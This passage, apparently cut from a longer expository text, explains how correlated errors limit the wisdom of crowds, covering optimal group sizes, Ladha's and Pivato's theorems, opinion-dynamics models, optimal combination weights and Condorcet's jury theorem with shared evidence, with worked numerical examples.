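Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m, namely bρm, which rises with m, and A(1 − ρ)/m, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best group size is

m = √[(A/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With ρ = 0.1 and a group that costs ten times as much as a member, the best group size m is √90, or about 9.5, and groups of nine and ten do equally well. The best size does not depend on the budget, so doubling the budget should double the number of groups, each the same size as before.

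Suppose a pane costs £10, a guest costs £1 and the host has £1,000. With σ² = 1, fifty panes with ten guests each give a variance of 0.0038. One pane with 990 guests gives 0.101, almost 27 times as much, although nearly twice as many people have guessed. Ninety panes with one guest each give 0.011. The optimum is fairly flat, since groups of five or twenty raise the variance by only about 10 to 15 per cent, so a rough estimate of ρ is good enough. But with a ρ of 0.8, like that of the growth forecasters, the best group size falls to 1.6, and nearly all the money should go to new groups.

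The formula assumes that the groups have nothing in common. If one factory made all the panes and its machine bends the glass the same way every time, every entry in the table includes the variance of the factory's error, and the variance of the combined estimate can't fall below that amount, however many panes there are. The same happens when a pollster adds newspapers that all take their stories from one agency.

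### Ladha's and Pivato's theorems

A vote is a signal too, so the average covariance also matters for elections. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion survives correlated votes if the average covariance is small enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his theorem. Score a vote 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, let p̄ be the average probability of a correct vote, and suppose that p̄ is above one half. Divided through by n², Ladha's lower limit on the probability that the majority is right becomes

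(p̄ − ½)²/[(p̄ − ½)² + average covariance of the votes]

As the average covariance goes to zero with p̄ fixed, the limit goes to 1. The guarantee is cautious because it uses only the mean and variance of the number of correct votes. For 101 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6, it gives a lower bound of 81 per cent on the probability that the majority is right, while the true probability is about 98 per cent. If every pair of voters has a correlation of 0.1, the bound never exceeds 29 per cent, however many voters there are, which is useless because a single voter is right 60 per cent of the time.

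Arrhenius and Markström illustrate its weakness with an electorate in which exactly (n + 1)/2 of the n votes are always correct, with each possible set of correct voters equally likely. The majority is always right, yet they write that the limit goes to zero. This seems to be a slip. The number of correct votes never varies, so the negative covariances between votes exactly cancel their variances. The average covariance is therefore zero, and the limit equals 1.

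Votes can stay correlated without making the majority wrong, as a construction by Peleg and Zamir (2008) in *Condorcet Jury Theorem* shows. Slightly more than half of the voters always vote correctly, and the rest copy one person. If that person is right half of the time, the average covariance stays near 1/16 and Ladha's limit near one half, but the majority is always right. It needs only more than half of the votes to be correct, even if the exact share keeps varying. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a threshold for voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader. If everyone, including the leader, is right with probability 0.6, the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right when each voter follows the leader less than one time in six (a correlation below about 0.028). An average of numerical estimates has no such threshold, and any constant positive correlation leaves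 a permanent error in it.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extended Ladha's theorem to any rule that averages the votes, written as numbers or lists of numbers, and determines the outcome from that average. These rules include majority and plurality voting, the plain average of estimates, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. Nobody knows the exact covariances in a real electorate, so he considers a family of possible societies of every size, which he calls a culture. A culture is *sagacious* for a rule if it meets three conditions.

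He calls one of them *identification*. It requires each voter's expected vote, given the state, to point to the right answer, by some margin where the outcomes are separate options. For estimates this means that everyone is unbiased, and for yes-or-no votes that everyone's probability of being right exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. *Asymptotic determinacy* requires the average variance of the votes, divided by the number of voters, to go to zero. Voters may therefore become more erratic as the society grows, as long as their average variance grows more slowly than the population. *Asymptotically weak average covariance* requires the average covariance between different voters to go to zero, even in the worst society of each size that the culture allows.

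By the theorem, the probability that the rule's outcome in a sagacious culture is within any fixed distance of the truth approaches 1 as the population grows. If each voter's expected vote points to the right answer, so does the average of the expected votes, because the averages that yield that outcome form a convex set. The variance of the average vote equals the average covariance, which goes to zero under the other two conditions. By Chebyshev's inequality, the actual average is then close to the expected one with high probability, so the rule's outcome is at or near the truth.

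If the error shared by a group of signals is treated as fixed, those signals can't separate it from the quantity being estimated. If the shared error instead varies randomly from group to group, the average covariance between signals in a group doesn't approach zero as the group grows, because the mean of the off-diagonal entries in the covariance matrix is κ² at every group size.

Negative covariances satisfy the theorem's conditions as well as zero covariances do, and Pivato writes that for epistemic democracy there is "no such thing as 'too much' anticorrelation between voters". He uses this to argue for a free press, adversarial courts and opposing parties. In a large population, negative covariances can help only by offsetting positive ones between other pairs of voters, because the variance of the average cannot fall below zero.

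### Networks of acquaintances

Pivato then asks which social networks keep the average covariance small. In his simplest model, voters are correlated only with their direct neighbours in the network, and no covariance exceeds a fixed limit. Each row of the table then has one non-zero entry off the diagonal for each of the voter's neighbours, so the average covariance goes to zero if the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. Suppose each person in a population of a million has 500 acquaintances, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 between acquaintances and zero between everyone else. Averaging their estimates is then as accurate as averaging those of about 4,000 independent people. With ten million people and still 500 acquaintances each, the equivalent number is about 40,000.

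A few people may have an enormous number of links. In many social networks the share of people with k links falls roughly as k^(−α), with α between 2 and 3, so the average number of links is finite despite these hubs. But the model assumes that a hub's followers are uncorrelated with one another, which is hard to believe. Suppose a tenth of the population follows one broadcaster, and each follower takes on part of its error. The links to the broadcaster add only 0.2 to the average number of links per person, but any two followers now share an error even though no link joins them. Pairs of followers fill a hundredth of the covariance table at every population size. If their covariance is 0.3 and everybody's variance is 1, the variance of the average cannot fall below 0.003, so averaging the whole population is at most as accurate as averaging 333 independent people.

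Pivato's more general model allows for correlation between people who are not neighbours, as long as it fades with their distance in the network, counted in links. If you multiply the number of people at each distance by the covariance at that distance and add up the results, the total must grow more slowly than the population. On a square grid there are 4r people at distance r, so a covariance that shrinks by any fixed factor with each link meets this condition. The same is true in a branching network where everyone has three links and no path loops back, although there are 3 × 2^(r−1) people at distance r. Pivato asks there for a covariance that falls by more than half at each link, which keeps the total finite, but this is stricter than necessary. Only a limited number of people lie within a given distance of anyone, so as the population grows, nearly all pairs end up far apart and almost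 uncorrelated. For the same reason, even slowly fading correlation leaves no permanent error along the shop window, where there are only two people at each distance.

These models treat the network as given, but Pivato warns that people choose friends who already agree with them. He also notes that concentrated media ownership leaves most voters with very few independent sources, so the number of groups, K, stops growing.

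### Discussion before the average

People often talk before anyone collects their opinions. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's, using weights that add up to 1. A person's *influence* is the total weight that everyone, including that person, gives to their opinion, so the average influence is also 1. After one round of discussion, the plain average of the new opinions equals the average of the old ones weighted by influence.

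Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.1 to one commentator and 0.9 to their own opinion, while the commentator listens to nobody. If the errors are independent, the average opinion before the discussion is consistent. In a large population, the average is off by a tenth of the commentator's error after one round of discussion and by 65 per cent of it after ten, because each round mixes that error into everyone's opinion. Someone who knew the weights could still undo one round by subtracting the commentator's share from each opinion. As the rounds continue, everyone's opinion approaches the commentator's, and in the limit the opinions no longer contain anyone else's original signal.

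Pivato proves that a sagacious culture stays sagacious after a round of discussion if no one's influence exceeds a fixed limit D, however large the society becomes. This condition excludes commentators whose influence grows without limit as the society does. The proof multiplies each covariance by the influences of the two people concerned. Since neither influence exceeds D, the average covariance after the discussion is at most D² times what it was before.

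That step is valid only if the covariances are not negative. Suppose half of the population has the error +c and the other half −c, so the plain average is exactly right. If each person in the first half has an influence of 1.5 and each person in the second half 0.5, no individual has a large influence, but the average after the discussion is θ + 0.5c for any population size. The proposition therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that no two errors are negatively correlated. It can fail for opposing factions, which Pivato recommends as a source of negative correlation. Such factions improve the average only if neither side has more influence than its share of the population.

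Limiting each person's influence in one round does not limit it over many rounds. Suppose everyone in an organisation adopts their superior's opinion in each round, each superior has two direct subordinates, and the founder listens to nobody. In a single round, no one determines the opinions of more than three people, including themselves, and one round only about doubles the variance of the average opinion. But an organisation with 20 levels has 1,048,575 members, and after 19 rounds all of them hold the founder's opinion. When discussion continues until everybody agrees, the error depends on each person's influence on the final consensus. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites a 2010 result by Golub and Jackson that the consensus of a large society is right with high probability if no individual or small group keeps a disproportionate share of that long-run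 influence.

Braha and de Aguiar study voters who have no evidence of their own. A few committed leaders never change their minds, and the other voters repeatedly copy a randomly chosen person, who may be a leader or another voter. Suppose five leaders back the right option and two the wrong one. If the voters copied only the leaders, each would be right with probability 5/7, independently of the others, and the majority of a very large electorate would almost certainly be right. When the voters also copy one another, each is still right with probability 5/7, but their votes are positively correlated. According to Braha and de Aguiar's formula, the probability of a correct majority then approaches 57/64, or 89 per cent, rather than 1 as the electorate grows.

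They also simulated 501 voters on networks with about eight links per voter. When a few hubs held many of the links, the votes were more strongly correlated and the majority was right less often than when the links were random. The votes were less correlated and the majority was right more often when the voters stood in a ring and copied only those nearby, and also when a few of the ring's links led to distant voters.

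## Whether a better rule than averaging can remove the shared error

The plain average gives every guest the same weight, but a host who knows how the guests' errors vary together can choose other weights. The best weights remove the shared error completely in some crowds and do not reduce it at all in others, depending on how the shared error enters the signals. Knowing the strength of the correlation helps little in predicting which will happen.

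### The best weights

Each guest i gets a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1 so that the weighted average is unbiased. Σ, without a subscript, is the table of error covariances, w is the column of weights and 1 is a column of n ones. The variance of the weighted average is wᵀΣw, the sum of all the entries in the table after each is multiplied by the weights of the two guests concerned.

Suppose that one guest's error has a larger covariance with the error of the weighted average than another guest's has. Moving a little weight from the first guest to the second then lowers the variance. At the best weights no such move can help, so every guest's error has the same covariance, λ, with the error of the weighted average. In symbols, Σw = λ1. Multiplying both sides by the inverse table Σ⁻¹, which undoes multiplication by Σ, gives w = λΣ⁻¹1. The weights must add up to 1, which fixes λ:

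w = Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), with variance 1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

The best weights are proportional to the row sums of Σ⁻¹, and the precision of the resulting estimate is the sum of all the entries of Σ⁻¹. Statisticians call this the best linear unbiased rule, where "linear" means the estimate is a weighted sum of the signals. If the errors are uncorrelated, each guest's weight is proportional to that guest's precision.

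Correlation can change the weights a great deal. The table shows them for two sources whose errors have variances 1 and 4.

| Correlation between the errors | Weight on the more accurate source | Weight on the less accurate source | Precision of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 1.84 |
| 0.99 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 13.1 |

The more accurate source has precision 1 by itself, so at a correlation of 0.5 the other source adds nothing. Above 0.5 the less accurate source becomes useful again, with a negative weight, because its error is largely an enlarged copy of the more accurate source's error. If it gives a higher number than the more accurate source, both are probably too high, and the best estimate lies below both. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, whose 1969 paper started most of the research on combining forecasts, argued that negative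 weights were anomalous. Clemen (1989) notes in *Combining forecasts*, a review of more than 200 works, that J. P. Dickinson offered an explanation of them in 1975.

If all guests have the same error variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, every row of the covariance matrix Σ has the same total, σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With equal weights, every guest's error then has the same covariance with the error of the average, which is the condition for the best weights. The plain average is therefore the best linear rule, and no weights summing to one can bring the error variance below ρσ².

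With normal errors, no rule of any other kind extracts more from the signals either. The probability density of the signals x is then proportional to exp[−½(x − θ1)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − θ1)]. After multiplying out the exponent, the only terms that contain θ are

θ(1ᵀΣ⁻¹x) − ½θ²(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

The signals appear here only in 1ᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the best weighted average times its precision, so that one number contains everything the signals reveal about θ. Prior knowledge can still reduce the error, as it did for the observer who expected 850 beans. Other distributions may allow a better rule, as in the coin-toss game. If only the own errors have an unusual shape, a median may remove them better than the mean does, but if those errors are symmetric, the median still converges to θ + c.

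In a large panel, the best mix of people depends more on covariance than on accuracy. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers types of forecaster whose errors covary more within a type than between types. The most accurate type should make up most of a small group, while the type with the least covariance among its own members should make up most of a large one. Suppose one type has error variance 1 and covariance 0.3 between members, another has variance 3 and covariance 0.1, and the covariance between the types is 0.05. The best plain average of three people uses only the accurate type. In a group of unlimited size, five members in six should come from the less accurate type, which lowers the remaining error variance to 0.092, from 0.3 with the accurate type alone.

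### Unequal loadings

In every party so far the pane has shifted all guesses by the same amount. Now suppose that half of the guests (group A) sit near the jar and half (group B) sit further back, where the pane distorts twice as much. Guest i's signal is

xᵢ = θ + bᵢc + εᵢ

where the *loading* bᵢ, which measures how strongly the shared error moves the signal, is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The errors of any two guests are positively correlated, with covariance κ² within group A, 2κ² between the groups and 4κ² within group B. The average covariance tends to 2.25κ², so the plain average has a permanent error.

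In a large crowd the average of group A converges to θ + c and the average of group B to θ + 2c. The difference between them is c, so subtracting it from group A's average removes the shared error:

2 × mean(A) − mean(B) → θ

Suppose the distorting pane's variances apply, with κ = 30 and s = 50, and a jar of 810 beans sits behind a pane with c = 30. Group A's average is near 840 and group B's is near 870, so the rule gives about 810, while the plain average gives about 855. The rule assigns group B a negative weight, although each of its members is trying to report the right number.

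Correcting the shared error this way magnifies the guests' own errors. Each group's average has own-error variance 2s²/n, and the rule multiplies group A's by 4, so the total is 10s²/n, compared with s²/n for the plain average with a clear pane. The rule's precision therefore grows in proportion to the number of guests, but at a tenth of the clear-pane rate. In a small crowd, a partial correction works better. With ten guests, the best weights on the two group averages are 1.21 and −0.21, and the typical error is 36 beans, against 48 for the plain average. With a thousand guests, the best weights are close to 2 and −1, and the typical error is 5 beans, against 45 for the plain average.

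In general, the precision of a large crowd, as a fraction of what it would be without the shared error, equals the variance of the loadings divided by their mean square.

| Loadings of the two halves | Share of the clear-pane precision | Guests needed to replace one clear-pane guest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.2% | 442 |
| 1 and 2 | 10% | 10 |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 2 |
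| −1 and 1 | 100% | 1 |

A floor remains when the shared error moves the signals in the same proportions as the state does. If every loading is 1, raising θ by ten beans and lowering c by ten leaves every signal unchanged, so no rule can use the signals to tell the two situations apart. If the loadings are 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the same change lowers every guess in group B by ten. Some signals, such as those of neurons in the brain, respond unequally to the state. If signal i moves by aᵢ when the state moves by one unit, the floor remains when the loadings bᵢ are proportional to aᵢ.

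A few unusual guests can lower the floor but not remove it. Earlier, an eleventh guest with loading 2 made the average of ten worse. With κ² = 0.1 and s² = 0.9, the best weight for that guest is −0.009, which lowers the variance from 0.1900 to 0.1899. With a thousand ordinary guests, the same guest gets a weight of −0.099 and lowers the variance from 0.1009 to 0.0911, which is below the floor of 0.1 for ordinary guests alone. Ten such guests would lower the floor to 0.047. The floor reaches zero only if the sum of the squared differences between the loadings and their mean grows without limit as the crowd grows.

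With several shared errors, the rule has to cancel all of them at once. If the factory's machine adds an error d to every guess, in addition to the pane's error, then 2 × mean(A) − mean(B) converges to θ + d. Experts can also share several errors. In a model by Broomell and Budescu, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the same few cues, such as medical tests or stock prices, plus random noise. Suppose that each cue is an estimate of the state. If the experts weight the cues differently enough, someone who knows their weights can recover every cue from a large panel's opinions. Even then, the panel can do no better than the best combination of the cues. An error that affected all the cues equally would pass into every opinion in full, because each expert's weights add up to 1.

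Sometimes the correlation between signals can even be the only thing that reveals the answer. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) gives an example with two equally likely states and two signals that each take the value a or b. The signals always differ in the first state and always match in the second. Each signal alone is equally likely to be a or b in both states, so it reveals nothing, but the two together reveal the state exactly. In the paper's model, agents take turns choosing which source to consult, and all of them choose a third, noisy signal because each signal in the pair is useless without the other.

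### What dependent sources are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how dependence between information sources affects a decision maker. In their model, several sources estimate the same quantity, with errors whose joint distribution is known. They focused on normal errors, which are tractable and which they thought a reasonable approximation in practice. If the errors have covariance matrix Σ, the sources add precision 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1. When each source alone has error variance σ², multiplying this precision by σ² gives the effective number of sources, which, as before, never exceeds 1/ρ if all pairs have the same correlation ρ.

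*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains this result geometrically, using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The n signals are the coordinates of one point. When the state rises by one bean, the whole cloud of possible points moves one unit along every axis, a distance of √n along the diagonal. If the errors are independent, the cloud is round, with standard deviation σ in every direction, so the movement is √n/σ standard deviations, which keeps growing as signals are added. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the cloud is stretched along the same diagonal, where its standard deviation is σ√[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For large n, both the movement and this standard deviation grow like √n, so their ratio approaches 1/(σ√ρ), and the precision, which is the square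 of the ratio, approaches 1/(σ²ρ).

With loadings of 1 and 2, the cloud is stretched in a direction about 18 degrees away from the diagonal. The movement caused by the state then has a component across the cloud's thin direction, and this component keeps growing relative to the spread. Its squared length is a tenth of the whole movement's squared length, which is the 10 per cent in the table of loadings.

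Clemen and Winkler also studied the *value of information*, the amount by which information raises a decision-maker's expected payoff. They concluded that when sources are positively dependent, the value added by each further source can fall rapidly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information. Suppose each bean is worth a penny and the host offers to sell the jar for 850 pence. A buyer expects 850 beans, with a standard deviation of 40, so buying without further information gains nothing on average. Someone who knew the exact number would buy only when the jar held more than 850 beans, and would gain an average of 16 pence per offer.

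Guesses from behind the pane, with κ = 30 and s = 50, help the buyer less. One guess is worth 9.0 pence, two are worth 10.4 and ten are worth 12.2. An eleventh adds 0.05 pence, and an unlimited number is worth 12.8 pence, or 80 per cent of the value of perfect information. Ten guesses with independent errors of the same size would be worth 14.5 pence. In 1989, Robert Clemen and John Guerard applied the idea of equivalent independent experts to forecasts of US national product. According to Clemen's review, they found that one econometric forecast was worth obtaining for the current quarter but a second apparently was not.

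By this formula, positively correlated sources can be worth more than the same number of independent ones. In the abstract of *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) states that m dependent experts are worth at most m independent ones. This holds if all pairs have the same positive correlation, but not for every pattern of positive correlation. For example, three equally accurate sources are worth ten independent ones if the first has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two, and those two are uncorrelated with each other. The best weights are then −2, 1.5 and 1.5. Morrison and Schmittlein warned that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives "bizarre results" as the error covariances approach singularity, the point at which some weighted combination of the errors has no variance. The three sources are close to that point, so the figure of ten is arithmetically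 correct but depends heavily on the correlation of 0.7.

### Overlapping information

Sources often depend on one another because they have seen some of the same data. Clemen's 1987 paper *Combining Overlapping Information* examined this case for normal and yes-or-no data and reported some surprising effects on the final distribution. Simple cases with independent, equally precise measurements explain the resulting weights.

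Suppose one expert reports the average of four measurements and another reports one of those four. Their errors have variances in the ratio 1 to 4 and a correlation of 0.5, as in the second row of the table of two sources. The less accurate expert gets zero weight because the other's average already includes that measurement.

Suppose two experts each average eight measurements, with four measurements in common, so that together they have seen twelve. Averaging their reports counts the four shared measurements twice, which makes the variance 12.5 per cent larger than that of the average of all twelve. A third person then reports the average of the four shared measurements. This report contains no new data, but giving each expert's report a weight of 2/3 and the third report a weight of −1/3 removes the double counting and gives exactly the average of all twelve.

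The same subtraction can remove a permanent error. Suppose each expert averages four private measurements with the same four published ones, and let c be the error of the published average. As the number of experts grows, their average converges to θ + c/2, and no reweighting of equally placed experts can improve on that limit. The published average is θ + c, so doubling the experts' average and subtracting the published one gives an estimate that converges to θ. Seeing the published measurements can therefore improve the estimate more than consulting any number of additional experts who have read them.

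A shared expectation works like a published report. Suppose all the guests believe, before looking, that the jar holds about 850 beans, and each reports a best guess halfway between 850 and what the jar looks like to them. Even with a clear pane, the average guess for a jar of 810 converges to 830, and to get the right answer someone has to double the average's distance from 850. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that averaging predictions with fixed positive weights distorts the forecasters' information in this way, making the result under-confident, or too close to what everybody believed at the start. It adds that the common explanation, that averages count shared information too often, is not entirely accurate, because a linear rule also tends to give private information too little weight.

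### When nobody knows the correlations

The main objection to all these corrections is that they assume the covariances are known. In the example of the three sources, the weights −2, 1.5 and 1.5 give a variance of 0.1 if the two correlations are 0.7. If they are 0.65, the variance is 0.7, which is worse than the 0.62 of the plain average. If they are 0.6, it is 1.3, which is worse than using one source alone. Winkler noted in 1981 that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence between the sources.

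An analyst can estimate the covariances from past errors, but a panel of 40 forecasters has 820 variances and covariances. Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero and the analyst estimates the best weights for m forecasters from T past cases. On average, the variance of the resulting forecast is (T − 1)/(T − m) times what the true best weights would give. With 20 forecasters and 40 past cases, the factor is 1.95. If equal weights were already nearly best, using estimated weights instead almost doubles the variance.

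Weights based on estimated correlations have also done poorly on real forecasts. According to Clemen's review, Paul Newbold and Granger found this in 1974 when they compared methods on economic series. Winkler and Spyros Makridakis confirmed it in 1983 with data from a forecasting competition that covered 1,001 series. In a simulation by Derek Bunn and a colleague, ignoring the correlation between two forecasts improved the result when there were fewer than 30 past observations, the correlation was positive and the variances were roughly equal. These studies are weak evidence about crowds with clearly unequal loadings. When forecasters have similar accuracy and similar correlations, the plain average is close to the best rule, so estimated weights can improve on it only slightly.

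In a large crowd, a rough idea of the loadings can be enough to do better than the plain average. Suppose the host believes group B's loading is 2 when it is really b. The rule 2 × mean(A) − mean(B) then converges to θ + (2 − b)c, while the plain average converges to θ + (1 + b)c/2. The rule has the smaller permanent error for any b between 1 and 5. If b is 1.9, its typical permanent error is 3 beans, compared with 43.5 for the plain average.

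A decision-maker who understands each source by itself but knows nothing about the correlations between them can choose the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across all possible correlations. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that with two states and two actions, this rule is to use the best single source and ignore the others.

In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment gains 30 if the patient has Covid and loses 20 if it is flu. Covid causes a cough in 90 per cent of patients and a fever in 50 per cent, and for flu the figures are reversed. No study has measured how often the symptoms occur together. Treating every patient who coughs has an expected payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5, and treating every patient without a fever has an expected payoff of 6.5. Neither figure depends on the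 correlation between the symptoms. If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best rule would be to treat everybody except patients with a fever and no cough, for a payoff of 8.75. That is 0.25 more than treating every patient who coughs, but under the least favourable correlation the same rule earns only 7.5, which is 1 less.

The proof describes each treatment rule by two chances, the chance that it treats a patient with Covid and the chance that it treats a patient with flu. Rules that use one symptom can achieve certain pairs of chances, and tossing a coin to choose which symptom to use can also achieve mixtures of those pairs. With two states, there is always some correlation under which using both symptoms achieves nothing beyond these mixtures. The expected payoff is a weighted sum of the two chances, so a mixture cannot do better than the best rule in it.

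More sources become useful when there are more actions to choose from. If the doctor also has a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, using the cough to decide on the first treatment and the fever to decide on the second guarantees 17, while either symptom alone guarantees 15. With two states, a decision-maker choosing among n actions never needs more than n − 1 sources, however many are available. With three or more states, using several sources can help even when there are only two actions.

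Knowing that the sources are linked only by a shared cause does not help. De Oliveira and colleagues show that a shared cause can produce any correlation, since it could be a complete list of what each source will report. If the decision-maker knows the correlations within separate groups of sources but not between the groups, each group counts as one source in the theorem.

A similar argument applies to numerical estimates. Suppose the host knows the standard deviation of each guest's error but nothing about the correlations. A weighted average with positive weights is least accurate when the errors are perfectly correlated. Its standard deviation is then the weighted average of the guests' own, which is never below the smallest of them, so relying on the most accurate guest alone gives the best worst-case accuracy. If the guests are equally accurate, the plain average does as well as any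 single guest in the worst case and better under every other correlation, so the worst case gives no reason to consult only one of them.

### Learning from cases with known answers

Opening past jars reveals the typical size of the shared error, and it can also remove a stable error. Suppose that a very large crowd's average has the error μ + c, where μ is the same at every party and c is new each time, with mean zero and variance κ². The host opens T jars, averages the errors and subtracts the result from the next estimate. This removes μ. It also brings in the average of T old values of c, which are unrelated to the new one, so the remaining variance is

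κ²(1 + 1/T)

The variance cannot fall below κ², however many jars the host opens. With κ = 30 and a stable error of 25 beans, the typical error is 39 beans without the correction and 31 with a correction based on ten opened jars, and it approaches 30 as the number of opened jars grows. The correction makes the estimate worse if the stable error is smaller than κ/√T, which is 9.5 beans for ten jars.

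Past cases can show how strongly c affects each signal, but not what c is in a new case. If group B's errors were about twice group A's at every earlier party, the host can use 2 × mean(A) − mean(B) at the next one to cancel the new c without knowing its value. This works only if the loadings differ and stay the same from case to case. If everyone has the same loading, no number of past cases helps to cancel the new c.

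Some errors are specific to a question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that different models' errors on the same estimation question had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 even after a common trend was removed. Learning the correct answers to other questions would not reveal this shared error.

The known cases may also be correlated with one another. Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers, and the usual score treats these questions as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) re-examines three studies and finds that questions about the same kind of quantity in different regions and periods carried only about half to three quarters of the information that independent questions would have. The usual score therefore overstated the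 evidence against every expert. Correcting it did not reverse the overall conclusion about any panel, but it changed the experts' weights and could lift individual experts above the conventional threshold.

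## Majority votes by people who share evidence

The corrections for a shared error use numerical estimates. Many groups instead vote between two answers, and the verdict depends only on whether more than half of the votes are correct. A shared error always shifts an average, but it may change the size of a majority without changing the verdict.

### Condorcet's theorem and its premises

Condorcet's theorem assumes that, given the state, voters are right independently and with the same probability p, above one half. The law of large numbers then implies that a very large group will almost certainly have a correct majority, but it does not explain why every increase in size helps.

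When two voters join a group of 2m + 1, an odd number that rules out ties, they can change the verdict only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They turn a correct verdict into a wrong one with probability C·p^(m+1)·q^(m+2), and a wrong verdict into a correct one with probability C·p^(m+2)·q^(m+1), where q is 1 − p and C is the number of ways 2m + 1 votes can split m to m + 1. Correcting a wrong verdict is therefore p/q times as likely as overturning a correct one, or 1.5 times as likely if p is 0.6.

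If voters differ in competence, a larger group can do worse. One person who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, because the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 if everyone's competence exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

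That limit is hard to believe for real electorates. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 independent voters, each right with probability 0.51, would produce a wrong majority in about one of every eight billion elections. They attribute this implausible result to the assumption that voters are independent. They also assume that people vote for the answer they believe is right, which strategic voters may not do.

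### When circumstances change everyone's competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that votes are independent given the *problem*, rather than given the state alone. The problem is the state together with every circumstance that influences more than one voter. Let P be the probability that a voter is right, given the problem. P varies from one occasion to the next because some problems are harder than others, but on any one occasion it is the same for all voters. If the voters are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that such a P exists.

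Once the problem is fixed, the share of correct votes in a growing group converges to P. The majority is then almost certainly right if P is above one half and almost certainly wrong if P is below it. If P is exactly one half, the majority is right half of the time. Averaging over problems gives the limit:

Pr(majority right) → Pr(P > ½) + ½ Pr(P = ½)

Voters' average competence does not determine this limit. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, voters are right with probability 0.99 on the half of the problems that are easy and 0.49 on the half that are hard. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time, but a very large group is right only half of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the hard problems. A large group of voters with a competence of 0.51 on every problem would almost always be right, although each voter would be right much less often than in the example.

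A description of the problem must include the state as well as the common influences. Suppose people in central London vote on whether the streets are wet in Windsor, and each judges by the weather in London, which also affects the streets in Windsor. Given the weather, one person's vote reveals nothing more about another's. But if Windsor is dry when it rains in London, everybody who voted "wet" is wrong together. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) therefore distinguishes independence given nothing, given the state, given the common causes, and given both the state and the common causes. Theorems about majorities require voters to be *right* independently of one another, which doesn't follow from independent opinions unless the state is also fixed.

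### Evidence that misleads the whole jury

In a trial, the jurors all see the same witnesses and exhibits. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, compare two causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

Condorcet: state → each juror's vote

Shared evidence: state → body of evidence → each juror's vote

In the diagram with shared evidence, guilt or innocence affects the votes only through the evidence. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another and of whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. Under Condorcet's premises, those votes would not change your prediction of the eleventh juror's vote. If the jurors share evidence, you would infer that it is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

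Dietrich and List define the *ideal vote* as the vote of a perfect interpreter of the evidence who doesn't know the truth. It can be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They define a juror's competence as the probability of matching the ideal vote, and assume it is above one half for every possible body of evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches one, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the ideal vote is correct.

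Suppose the evidence points to the truth in five cases out of six and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.8. A single juror is then right with probability (5/6 × 0.8) + (1/6 × 0.2) = 0.7. A jury of three is right 76 per cent of the time and a jury of eleven 82.6 per cent. No jury of any size can exceed 83.3 per cent.

The shared evidence also limits how confident a court can be in a conviction. Suppose guilty and innocent defendants are equally common. If jurors are independently right with probability 0.7, a unanimous vote by twelve of them makes guilt about 26,000 times as likely as innocence. If they share evidence as in the example, guilt is only five times as likely as innocence, even after a unanimous vote by ten million jurors. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95 per cent could then never convict on the jury's vote alone. In a very large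 jury, a unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than the expected 80 to 20 split.

The size of the majority matters if some evidence is easier to read than other evidence, which Dietrich and List's model allows. Suppose half of all cases have clear evidence, which misleads 1 per cent of the time and which jurors read correctly with probability 0.95. The other half have confusing evidence, which misleads 30 per cent of the time and which jurors read correctly with probability 0.55. A very large jury is right in 84.5 per cent of all cases, but it is right in 99 per cent of those where the vote splits 95 to 5 and in only 70 per cent of those where it splits 55 to 45.

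More jurors could overcome misleading evidence if each brought new evidence, but courts let jurors use only what they have seen in the courtroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which people do bring new evidence, where doctors each run an independent test on the same patient. Even then, a faulty batch of test kits would give the tests a shared source of error.

### Larger groups are fallible but still better

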